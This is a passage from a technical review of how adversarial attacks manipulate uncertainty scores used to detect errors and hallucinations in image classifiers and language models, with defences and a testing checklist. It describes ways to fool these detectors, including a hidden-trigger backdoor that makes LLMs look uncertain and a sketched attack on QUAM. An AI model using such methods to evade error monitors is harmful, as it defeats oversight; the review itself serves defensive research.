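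Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST is the exception. With scores of 63.2 and 60.2, it still rejected altered digits somewhat more readily than clean ones, so Smith and Gal may have been partly right that better inference helps. But the advantage disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and the network had only about 100,000 weights. A stronger attack might also have lowered the MNIST scores, because the search wasn't perfect. PGD+ was meant to be stronger than plain PGD, but it left dropout with a higher score on MNIST.

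### How much depends on one re-run

All the results in that table use predictive entropy, so the evidence that mutual information fails as a detector of adversarial examples comes mainly from the re-run of the cats-and-dogs test, which used one dataset and one network with dropout in its last layers. The entropy results can't show whether mutual information fails too, because altered images can have lower entropy than clean ones and still have higher mutual information, as in the example with four dropout runs.

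No one seems to have independently replicated the re-run. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) cites PGD+ as evidence that Bayesian models are vulnerable but does not retest mutual information. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) compares a wide range of scores and finds that epistemic ones have limitations on out-of-distribution data. This is indirect evidence against the off-manifold argument, which needs epistemic scores to be reliably high on unfamiliar inputs.

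The closest separate evidence is an older study of speech recognition. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) altered recordings of spoken digits so that a recogniser transcribed them as other digits. They fitted a normal distribution to each score on clean recordings and flagged values that were unlikely under it. The table gives the AUROC for the larger of their two budgets, with the smaller in brackets.

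| Network | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble | 0.990 (0.996) | 0.993 (0.964) | 0.455 (0.461) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.978 (0.991) | 0.498 (0.411) | 0.637 (0.937) |
| Bayesian network | 0.988 (0.998) | 0.794 (0.462) | 0.667 (0.489) |

The ranking is the reverse of Smith and Gal's: entropy was reliable, and mutual information from dropout did no better than chance. The re-run also found that mutual information from dropout is a poor detector. But mutual information from an ensemble did very well, and nobody seems to have repeated the cats-and-dogs test with an ensemble. The high figures for entropy don't show that it is safe, because the attack didn't try to avoid the detector.

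Smith and Gal's positive result no longer seems to count as evidence, and the case against mutual information seems plausible but weakly supported.

### A checklist for the next claim

Feng and colleagues end their review with seven recommendations, and Carlini and Wagner had made several of their own. Together with the errors above, they give a list that a reader can apply to any new detector:

- Use an attack with many steps. On CIFAR-10, dropout averaged 77.0 against one step and 22.9 against 40.
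- Attack the uncertainty score as well as the label, and try more than one objective. Carlini and Wagner's first objective left 60% of the altered images detected, while their second succeeded 98% of the time.
- Attack the loss of the average prediction. By a formula that Rawat and colleagues derive, this weights each member's gradient by the probability it still gives to the right class. If two members give 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the attack concentrates on the member it hasn't yet fooled. Averaging the two losses would give equal weights. Däubener and colleagues found that using several samples weakened their attack on speech, so it is worth trying a single sample too.
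- Check that the code applies the softmax only once. With more than two classes, a second softmax also changes the direction of the attack.
- Fix the normalisation layers but keep dropout on. Otherwise the score can depend on which images are in the same batch, or the test may not include the randomness that produces the uncertainty.
- Record the gradients at every step. An attack with a gradient of zero doesn't move, and the model then looks robust. One earlier paper had reported that a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 97% accuracy on attacked MNIST digits. After Feng and colleagues fixed vanishing gradients and a double softmax, the figure was 2.2%.
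- Increase the budget until the detector fails. With a large enough budget the attacker can replace the image entirely, so a detector that never fails points to a broken attack. The next step is to attack the same network with its randomness fixed.
- If PGD fails, run a standard collection of attacks such as AutoAttack, which doesn't depend on settings chosen by the tester. Feng and colleagues found one defence that its developers had tested with a step size far larger than the whole budget.
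- Report how many altered images the detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the scores of altered and unaltered images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.728 would mean catching only about 7% of the altered ones.
- Report clean and noisy images separately. In the cats-and-dogs test, this would probably have exposed the damaged noisy images.
- Test on more than MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced the success of another detector to the borders of the digits, where pixels are almost always black until an attack changes them. The detector found no such difference on CIFAR-10.
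- Publish the code. Feng and colleagues could find Smith and Gal's errors only because the code was public, and they couldn't check two other claims of robustness for which no code was available.

*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) still makes this claim. It reports that epistemic uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout "rises sharply under attack" on photographs of faces, and recommends using it to flag anomalous inputs in deployment. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD, so the test meets the first item on the list. However, in their usual form all three are designed only to change the predicted label, and an average rise in uncertainty doesn't show how many altered faces a threshold would catch or how many clean ones it would reject.

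## Using the scores with language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives probabilities only for the next token, but the entropy formulas need a probability for each whole answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, which is too many to sum over, and many of them mean the same thing. Training several large models to form an ensemble also costs more than most users can afford.

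### What takes the members' place

Researchers have used four cheaper sources of multiple predictions.

| Source | What differs between predictions | What disagreement can show |
|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | The random choice of tokens | How widely this model's answers spread |
| One model, varied prompts | The input | How much the answer depends on wording or missing details |
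| One model, several small adapters | A small share of the weights | Uncertainty left by the fine-tuning data |
| Several different models | Weights, design and training data | Whether comparable models agree |

Only adapters and different models vary the weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. Adapters for the same model can share any mistake it learned in its original training. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, note that ensembles of adapters improve calibration but require significant computation. Separate models differ more, but they are whatever models companies happened to release rather than samples from a posterior.

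Varied prompts can be used as the members of an ensemble, but the resulting scores may measure something else. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) first gave ChatGPT different sets of worked examples and treated each set as a member. The expected entropy should have been much higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones, but the difference was very small.

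Researchers then varied the question itself. For "Who is the president of this country?", they would add clarifications that each name a different country. If the model gives a different answer with probability 1 under each clarification, all of the predictive entropy is mutual information, as it is when ensemble members assign probability 1 to opposite classes. But here the mutual information measures ambiguity in the question, which is aleatoric uncertainty. When a paper on language models reports mutual information, readers therefore have to check what the paper varied to compute it.

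### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and it has become a standard score for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) traces it to two principles: high entropy suggests missing knowledge, and the entropy should be over meanings instead of strings of tokens. The calculation has three steps:

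1. Sample N answers to the same question from one model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second, smaller model usually judges this.
3. Take the entropy of the groups' shares, −Σ (n/N) ln(n/N), where n is the number of answers in a group.

Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" include six that mean Canberra, three that mean Sydney and one that means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

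−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.898 nats

If all ten answers had different wording, the entropy over the raw strings would be ln 10, or 2.303.

The score depends on how the answers are grouped. "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" implies "Canberra", but a strict judge may decide that "Canberra" doesn't imply the longer answer. If this puts two of the six correct answers in a separate group, the score rises to 1.280, although the model's uncertainty about the city hasn't changed.

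The score also depends on the number of samples. With ten answers, the lowest score above zero is 0.325, which occurs when nine answers agree and one differs. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, its true entropy is 0.199, but all ten samples agree in 60% of trials, which gives a score of zero. More samples help but take more compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* presents a Bayesian estimator that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

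Long answers contain many claims, some true and some false, so *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores each claim separately. It draws 25 answers, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over these three groups. The entropy can't exceed ln 3, about 1.099.

### Why one model's answers mix the two kinds of uncertainty

All the samples come from the same weights, so predictive entropy equals expected entropy and the mutual information between answer and weights is zero. Semantic entropy's formula makes it a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and Hamidieh and colleagues label a similar score that way. Yet most people use such scores to find questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

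In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) show that high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty when only one answer is right. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of answers to the model's. With one right answer, this equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. For example, if there are three possible answers and the entropy is 0.898 nats, no answer has a probability above about 0.644, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.44 nats.

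Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because the model may assign high probability to a wrong answer. But a model with low average loss can't do this often. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.2 nats, and on 80% of questions it assigns at least 99% probability to one answer. Whenever that answer is wrong, the loss is at least 4.6 nats, so at most 5.4% of these high-probability answers can be wrong.

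Both guarantees fail when several answers are right. A model might give three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If those are also the true frequencies, its epistemic error is zero. If only the third answer is right, the error is 2.303. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those predictions can tell the cases apart.

### Estimating mutual information anyway

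One proposal is to estimate mutual information by prompting the model repeatedly, and *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts it to programs. The method adds an earlier answer to the prompt, asks again, and records how probable each answer is when each of the others is in the prompt. It uses these probabilities to build a joint distribution over pairs of answers, groups equivalent programs, and computes the mutual information between the first answer and the second.

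When a model gives two answers equal probability, the mutual information is 0 if the probabilities stay equal whichever answer the prompt contains, and 0.693 if the model always repeats the answer in the prompt. People who use this score hope that a model that knows the answer will ignore a wrong suggestion. But the weights never change, so the score measures how easily text in the prompt sways the model. Tomov and colleagues consider the assumptions behind this approach unrealistic.

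Another proposal is to compare different models. Tomov and colleagues compute ordinary mutual information from three of them. Hamidieh and colleagues need only the text of the answers. They measure how similar a model's answers are to each other and to those of other models, and take the difference as the epistemic part:

epistemic = average similarity within the model − average similarity to the other models

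Unlike mutual information, the epistemic part can be negative. If two answers have similarity 1 when they match and 0 otherwise, a model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% has a self-similarity of 0.52. If the other models always answer A, its similarity to them is 0.6, and the epistemic part is 0.52 − 0.6 = −0.08. Adding the aleatoric part, 0.48, gives a total of 0.4. This total is the average dissimilarity to the other models, so it is never negative.

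### How well the scores predict errors

Tomov and colleagues tested the scores on six models with 8 to 14 billion weights. TriviaQA has one right answer per question, while MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* have questions with several right answers, whose true frequencies the researchers estimated from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. The table shows the probability that a score correctly ranks two questions by the model's epistemic error, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers the results for different models or, for mutual information, for two ensembles of three models each.

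| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Mutual information, three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe of the model's internal state | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Mutual information computed across models whose weights actually differed did no better than chance on MAQA\*, so using an ensemble doesn't solve the problem. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores ranked errors in the wrong order.

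The definition of error makes these results look worse than most users would consider them. One question asks for a component of the fire triangle, and the estimated frequencies of the answers are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that always answers "heat" is right every time, but its error under this definition is very large because it gives the other two answers no probability.

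*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 scores on five models, using 539 questions that each come in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. Any valid answer counts as correct. A rating of 0 means rejecting answers at random, and 1 means rejecting the wrong ones first. Semantic entropy was rated 0.589 on single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several answers, so it was still useful, though clearly less so. The rating for the confidence that models state in words fell furthest, from 0.611 to 0.262.

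A model that assigns equal probability to four equally good answers has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.386 nats. A threshold of 1 nat would reject its answer but accept one from a model that splits its probability between Canberra and Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia.

Vague questions have the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification but chose one reading and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. On a mixture of vague and single-answer questions, semantic entropy scored 0.444. The main tests didn't include reasoning models, but a limited check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only scores computed from their text, showed the same decline. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that a separate signal of ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty,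 although its method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity.

Even when only one answer is right, semantic entropy misses mistakes that a model repeats consistently. Comparing the model's answers with those of other models can help detect them. Hamidieh and colleagues found that, among the 5% of answers with the highest self-consistency, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for the wrong answers. On a set of short factual questions, adding this disagreement to the score raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

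The main tests, on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five. The combined score had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks, by as much as 0.15. Both methods used ten answers, so the gain doesn't come simply from drawing more samples. Cross-model disagreement alone was worse than self-consistency on seven of the ten tasks, judged by the error rate on accepted answers over all rejection rates. Disagreement worked best where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly, and poorly on summaries, which have many good versions. It can also miss errors that the models share because they learned from similar data.

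### Do ensembles of large models stop disagreeing?

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* describes an effect it calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. Suppose half of a large population of networks give a class a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. Mutual information is then 0.368. Averaging the networks in random groups of four, and treating each group as one member, brings the predictions closer together and lowers mutual information to 0.087. With groups of sixteen, it is about 0.02. Predictive entropy stays at 0.693 throughout, so under the usual split, a growing share of the same uncertainty is classed as aleatoric.

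The paper hypothesizes that a large network acts like such a group because its layers average over many units. If so, retrained copies of a larger network would agree more, even on questions none of them could answer reliably. As predicted, wider digit-recognition networks had lower mutual information at about the same accuracy. Splitting large image models into varied parts recovered some of the lost disagreement.

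A score can fall without becoming less useful. With 24 image networks in groups of increasing size, mutual information became slowly worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures. But in the wider digit-reading networks, detection improved slightly while mutual information fell. A fixed threshold would have failed there, even though the ranking was better.

These experiments used small networks and image models. Together with the falling epistemic share that Christensen and colleagues found in larger image networks, they give a reason to expect the same in language models, but they don't demonstrate it. The disagreement that Hamidieh and colleagues measured doesn't refute it, because their models came from different companies and had different training data. A direct test would require retraining language models of several sizes from different random starts, which takes the computation that researchers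 are trying to avoid.

### What has been manipulated

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests attacks on the confidence that a model states in words, such as "80%". The attacks altered prompts for Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with further checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. They cut average stated confidence by up to 30%, and most of the defences tested either had no effect or made the problem worse.

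The altered prompts also changed many answers, and in some tests they changed every answer that had been correct. This makes the result hard to compare with the under-confidence attacks on images that kept the label fixed, because lower confidence is appropriate if the new answer is wrong.

Tampering with a model's training can raise its entropy without changing its answer. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models so that a hidden trigger in the prompt spread the probability across the options of a multiple-choice question while the same option remained the most likely. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally. The attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. On medical questions, which the fine-tuning hadn't covered, Mistral-7B's rate fell to 57.2%, but the rate remained high for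 the other three. Further training on clean data left Mistral-7B's rate at 100%, and removing a fifth of its weights reduced it to 76.8%.

The standard for success here is low. The reported figure is the lower of two rates: how often entropy rose at all, and how often the model needed a larger set of options to be reasonably sure of including the right one. Neither rate measures how many answers would cross a rejection threshold. The attacker also has to supply or alter the model, which is a different threat from an attacker who can only edit the question.

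Neither study attacked semantic entropy or mutual information, and neither tried to make a model look more certain. The closest result for a score based on sampled answers comes from Liu and colleagues' work on cascades, where altering images reduced the overlap between five responses. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) shows that training can shift semantic entropy. The fine-tuning made models less likely to repeat one wrong answer, which made errors easier to detect. Someone with access to the training could presumably make a model repeat wrong answers more often, but the experiments don't test that.

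The inequalities between the scores also hold for probabilities over groups of answers, so an attacker who got several models to give the same wrong answer every time would reduce all three scores to zero. The image experiments don't show how hard this is for text. Replacing a word can't be measured on the same scale as changing a pixel, and the attacker would need different language models to agree on the same false answer.

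## Making the scores harder to manipulate

Researchers have tested most defences on image classifiers, usually with predictive entropy or the top probability as the score. The table lists six defences in roughly the order a defender might try them.

| Defence | Main cost | Evidence under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images | Longer training, lower accuracy | Partial protection for entropy |
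| Rescaling low confidence upwards | Almost none | Lower calibration error, same ranking of inputs |
| Bayesian training against a random attacker | Longer training | Protection for entropy in a small network |
| More varied ensemble members | Training each member | Partial protection for the top probability |
| Searching for plausible models that disagree | A new search for every input | Tests used only unaltered images |
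| Certified bounds | Small networks, or many runs per input | Guaranteed limits on class probabilities, and so on entropy |

### Does adversarial training protect entropy?

In adversarial training, an attack alters each training image to raise the loss, and the network learns from the altered image. If the attack has ten steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Adversarial training is meant to protect the class label. In a paper first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, Ledda and colleagues asked whether it also protects the uncertainty score.

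They measured the uncertainty span, which is the gap between the highest and the lowest entropy that an attacker can reach within the perturbation budget:

span(x) = max H(f(x + δ)) − min H(f(x + δ))

Here f(x + δ) is the network's prediction for the altered image, and both searches cover all allowed changes δ. If an attacker can move a photograph's entropy between 0.1 and 1.6 nats, the photograph's span is 1.5 nats. The span accounts for both over-confidence and under-confidence attacks.

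Their theory covers two classes. Suppose a share z of the inputs at some point x belongs to class A. With enough data, ordinary training leads the network to output z. Now suppose an attacker can lower the probability of whichever class is correct by β. If the network outputs α for the clean input, its average loss under attack is

−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best output:

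α = z − β(2z − 1)

Adversarial training makes the network less confident because it multiplies the output's distance from one half by 1 − 2β. With β = 0.2, an output of z = 0.9 falls to 0.74, and its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.573 nats.

Ledda and colleagues infer that the network is also harder to make over-confident, because its entropy starts higher and has further to fall. That holds if the rejection threshold stays the same, but then the system also rejects more clean images. If the defender resets the threshold to accept the same share of clean images as before, lower confidence alone gives no protection. For example, halving the logits of a two-class network makes it less confident about every input except exact ties. This doesn't change how the inputs rank by confidence, so the same altered images get past the new threshold.

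Halving the logits would also shrink the span. If an attacker can move an input's log-odds anywhere from 1 to 5, halving reduces the span from 0.542 to 0.394 nats. A network that gives every class the same probability for every input has a span of zero, but it is useless. Real protection would come from a smaller β, which is a given in the formula.

The argument about under-confidence attacks is better. Adversarial training reduces the number of images an attacker can push to the decision boundary, so fewer can reach maximum entropy.

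### Spans of 23 defended networks

Ledda and colleagues measured the spans of 23 adversarially trained networks from the public RobustBench collection. They ran 150 steps of PGD on 8,000 test images from CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and on 8,000 from ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255.

| Dataset | Networks | Smallest mean span | Largest mean span | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
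| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 0.335 | 0.920 | ln 10 = 2.303 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 1.348 | 2.272 | ln 1000 = 6.908 |

The table leaves out a fifteenth CIFAR-10 network with a mean span of 0.149. Ledda and colleagues mark this result as unreliable because the network's design is known to obstruct attacks that follow gradients, which can make it look safer than it is.

On average, an attacker could still move entropy across 15% to 40% of its possible range on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet. The span varied a lot between images. For the ImageNet network with the largest mean span, 2.272, the standard deviation was 1.477.

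The span should be read alongside a second measure, as the CIFAR-10 network with the smallest span in the table shows. Its accuracy on clean images was 85.7%, but its average confidence was about 39 percentage points lower, so its small span may come partly from flat predictions. Higher accuracy under attack didn't reliably indicate a smaller span. This network kept 52.5% accuracy under standard attacks, while the network with the largest span kept 63.9%.

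Ledda and colleagues didn't run the same test on an undefended network, so their results can't show how much adversarial training reduced the span. They compare these results with their 2023 experiments, in which attacked networks rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones, but those experiments used other networks and a different mix of images.

A further test measured how well entropy separated CIFAR-10 photographs from 800 pictures of ten unfamiliar classes, after an over-confidence attack had lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar pictures. (The caption of the results table calls this an under-confidence attack.) Without an attack, six networks had AUROCs between 0.816 and 0.840. At 8/255, five of them fell to between 0.642 and 0.676, which is poor but better than chance. The sixth, which had the highest AUROC before the attack and the largest span in the table above, fell from 0.840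 to 0.348, so its entropy now tended to be lower for unfamiliar pictures than for familiar ones.

The same network did best when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, with its score falling only from 0.943 to 0.914. The other five networks already scored only 0.602 to 0.777 on clean digits, and fell to between 0.541 and 0.745. A defender therefore has to test a network on the kind of unfamiliar input it is likely to receive.

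Adversarial training seems to protect entropy from manipulation, but unevenly. The study used single networks, so it provides no evidence about mutual information or ensemble variance.

### Two defences aimed at calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues proposed two defences against their own calibration attacks. The first is adversarial training on images altered to make the model under-confident or over-confident without changing its predicted label. The second, compression scaling, is applied after training. It divides the range of confidence scores into equal intervals and maps each to a narrower, higher one, assuming that an accurate classifier's low confidence is often caused by an attack.

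The table shows how a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 performed under the maximum miscalibration attack, which lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all logits by one number chosen using clean data.

| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error, no attack | Calibration error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
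| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Ordinary adversarial training helped here compared with an undefended network, though it lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. With this architecture, it also protected calibration better than the specialised version on all three datasets. The specialised version may give the network less to learn from, because its altered images never cross the decision boundary and many only make a correct answer more confident.

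Compression scaling has the best results in the table largely because the table measures calibration error. A system that reported 88% confidence for every picture would have a calibration error near zero under any attack that leaves the labels unchanged, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which pictures to reject. Compression scaling has a milder form of this problem. As long as the intervals keep their order, it doesn't change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so if an attack has given wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, rescaling doesn't correct this. It also raises the confidence of wrong answers that the network had rightly been unsure about.

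It could still help someone who needs the average reported confidence to stay near the model's accuracy. But it doesn't protect selective prediction with a threshold set on clean images once the defender rescales that threshold too.

### A Bayesian model of the attacker

Ordinary adversarial training assumes one particular attack. In October 2025, Arce and colleagues proposed a framework that represents the attacker as a probability distribution p(x′ | x, w), the probability that a network with weights w receives x′ when the clean input is x. The defender can use this distribution during training or at prediction time.

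The training defence replaces the usual likelihood of each label with its average over possible attacks:

p(y | x, w) = ∫ p(y | x′, w) p(x′ | x, w) dx′

The method then fits a posterior over the weights that explains the labels even after an attack. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with a single worst-case attack and a single setting of the weights. After training, predictions take no more computation than with any other Bayesian neural network.

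The prediction-time defence is an attempt to work out what the input was before the attack. It averages the network's predictions for the training images, giving more weight to images that the attacker could plausibly have turned into x′. The "online" version also gives more weight to members that better explain x′. Both versions need the training set at prediction time. With 60,000 training images and ten members, each prediction is an average of 600,000 terms.

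The main tests used a small network on handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with changes of Euclidean length up to 2, or about 18/255 per pixel if spread evenly.

| Defence | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Adversarial training with a one-step attack | 87% | 14% |
| One-step attack plus random noise | 96% | 67% |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
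| Attacks from a second, trained network | 96% | 60% |
| Prediction-time defence, online version | 89% | 81% |

The second and third rows both use an even mix of clean and attacked images, so the large difference between them comes from adding noise to the attack. But the adversarial training in this comparison used a one-step attack. The usual standard is an attack with many steps, which might have narrowed the gap.

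Arce and colleagues also tested selective prediction under attack. They altered digits to cause errors and raise predictive entropy, and altered pictures of clothing, which were unfamiliar to the network, to lower it. The system rejected the half of the images with the highest entropy. The mixture of attacks and the trained attacker gave the highest accuracy on the accepted images at every budget, even though the prediction-time defences had kept more labels correct under strong attacks, so the defence that best protects labels may not best protect the score.

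On the wine data, an attack that raised entropy increased the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.63. With the trained attacker as a defence, the error rose only from 0.79 to 0.89. These figures measure error in the predicted quality, so they don't show how far an attacker could still move the variance. The selective-prediction test used only predictive entropy, although a Bayesian network's members would also have provided mutual information.

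### More members, or more different ones

Extra ensemble members help less the more they have in common, so an obvious remedy is to mix designs. Obadinma and colleagues altered images to make a vision transformer under-confident, which cut its average confidence from 88% to 40%. The altered images lowered a ResNet50's confidence much less, from 92% to 78%, or to 73% when the attacker used PGD. However, an attacker who has the weights of both networks can target their average output, and this test didn't include that attack.

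Ensemble members that share most of their weights are a poor substitute for complete networks. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* compares two ensembles on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar objects that ordinary classifiers tend to label with high confidence. An ensemble of complete networks of different sizes reached an AUROC of 0.709. An ensemble whose members shared one network except for a retrained last layer reached 0.562, below the 0.626 from a single network's entropy.

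A defender can also combine ensembles with adversarial training. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) reports that an ensemble of 50 adversarially trained models clearly separated real breast-cancer records from random numbers by predictive entropy, while a single ordinary model could not. The test did not include an attack on the score, and it doesn't distinguish the effect of using more models from the effect of adversarial training.

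### Searching for a model that disagrees

An ensemble can agree because its few members happen to miss a plausible alternative. If 1% of the posterior probability belongs to models that give a different answer, five random members will miss all of them 95% of the time. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* therefore presents a method, called QUAM, that searches for such models. For each input x, it starts from the trained weights w and looks for new weights v that solve

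maximise D(p(y | x, w), p(y | x, v)), subject to ln p(w | D) − ln p(v | D) ≤ γ

The D in front of the bracket is a divergence between the two predictions, and the D inside the posteriors is the training data. The condition keeps only models that explain the training data almost as well as the original. QUAM runs one search for each class, pushing the prediction towards that class. It then averages the divergence over the models it found, weighting each by how well it fits the training data.

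On ImageNet-O, this score reached an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.709 for the ensemble of complete networks. The two were nearly equal on ImageNet-A, at 0.872 and 0.874. For detecting the network's own errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs, this score reached 0.904 and the ensemble 0.780.

A full run needs 1,000 searches per ImageNet picture, one for each class, though the defender can search only the most probable classes. The searches changed only the model's last layer. Even with all the classes, scoring both special test sets took less computation than training one more ensemble member.

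QUAM should be harder to fool than a fixed ensemble, because an attacker can't know in advance which models the search will find. But both special test sets contain photographs that nobody had altered to lower the score, so they don't test this. The restriction to the last layer also suggests an attack. An attacker could alter an image until its internal features matched those of typical training images of some class. Any last layer that classified those training images confidently would also classify the altered image confidently, so the search would find little disagreement. Searching over earlier layers would make this attack harder but would take more computation.

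### Bounds that no attack can cross

The evidence for the defences so far comes from tests, and a stronger attack may overturn it. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can move an output beyond stated limits.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) calculates such limits for the mean prediction. The method divides the possible weights into small boxes. For each box, it tracks the full range of weights and allowed inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get the lowest and highest possible probability of each class. Averaging these limits, weighted by each box's posterior probability, gives limits for the mean prediction.

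One test used a network that separates speed-limit signs from warning signs, with an attack budget of 2/255. For one speed-limit sign, no attack within that budget could push the probability of the right class below 0.81, so an under-confidence attack can't raise predictive entropy above 0.486 nats. For a nonsense sign, neither class's probability could reach 0.75, so an over-confidence attack can't bring predictive entropy below 0.562 nats.

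These limits restrict how far an attacker can raise mutual information and ensemble variance, but not how far an attacker can lower them. Neither score can exceed predictive entropy, so both stay below 0.486 for the speed-limit sign. For the nonsense sign, all the members could still predict (0.6, 0.4), which would make both scores zero. Protecting the scores from over-confidence attacks requires limits on each member's predictions.

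The method's main drawback is that it is harder to use on large networks. It checked networks of about 5,000 weights in under a second. For a network with 471,000 weights, it gave useful limits on the traffic signs only when combined with adversarial training.

Randomized smoothing puts fewer restrictions on the network. The system adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting probabilities. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the average probability of a class is p, a standard result limits its value p′ after any change of Euclidean length up to R:

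Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) ≤ p′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 0.25, R = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the attacked probability must lie between 0.811 and 0.954. For two classes, this keeps entropy between 0.19 and 0.48 nats. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) certifies a model's calibration under attack by combining limits on confidence with guarantees that the label won't change.

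Smoothing each member separately would also give a lower limit on disagreement. Suppose two members have smoothed probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for class 1. Under the same attack, the first stays above 0.811 and the second below 0.189, so the gap between them is at least 0.622. The summed variance is then at least 2 × 0.311² = 0.193, and mutual information can't be lower than that. This requires many noisy runs of every member, and the example covers only a small attack. A change of length 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture alters each value by less than half a brightness step. A larger σ would cover larger changes, but the noise would hide more of the picture.

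A defender can use such limits without knowing whether anyone has altered an input. If an attacker changed an input by at most R, the original lies within R of the input that arrived. The system can therefore reject any input whose highest possible entropy within that distance is above the threshold. An over-confidence attack of that size then can't get an input accepted if the original's entropy was above the threshold. But with a threshold of 0.4, this rule would reject the example above, whose entropy is 0.325, because its upper limit is 0.48. The rule also makes under-confidence attacks easier, since a smaller change is enough to get an input rejected.

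### Checking several scores together

Once an ensemble has made its predictions, computing every score takes almost no extra computation. The system could use clean data to record the normal range for mutual information's share of predictive entropy at each level of entropy, and flag inputs that fall outside it. In the four-member example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, that share is 30%.

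This check could expose three of the four moves worked out for that example. Moving all the members to 0.65, or all to 0.5, lowers the share to zero, though a truly ambiguous image can do the same. Splitting the members between 0.99 and 0.01 raises the share to 92%, which would be just as unusual in an ensemble whose members rarely give opposite answers with such confidence.

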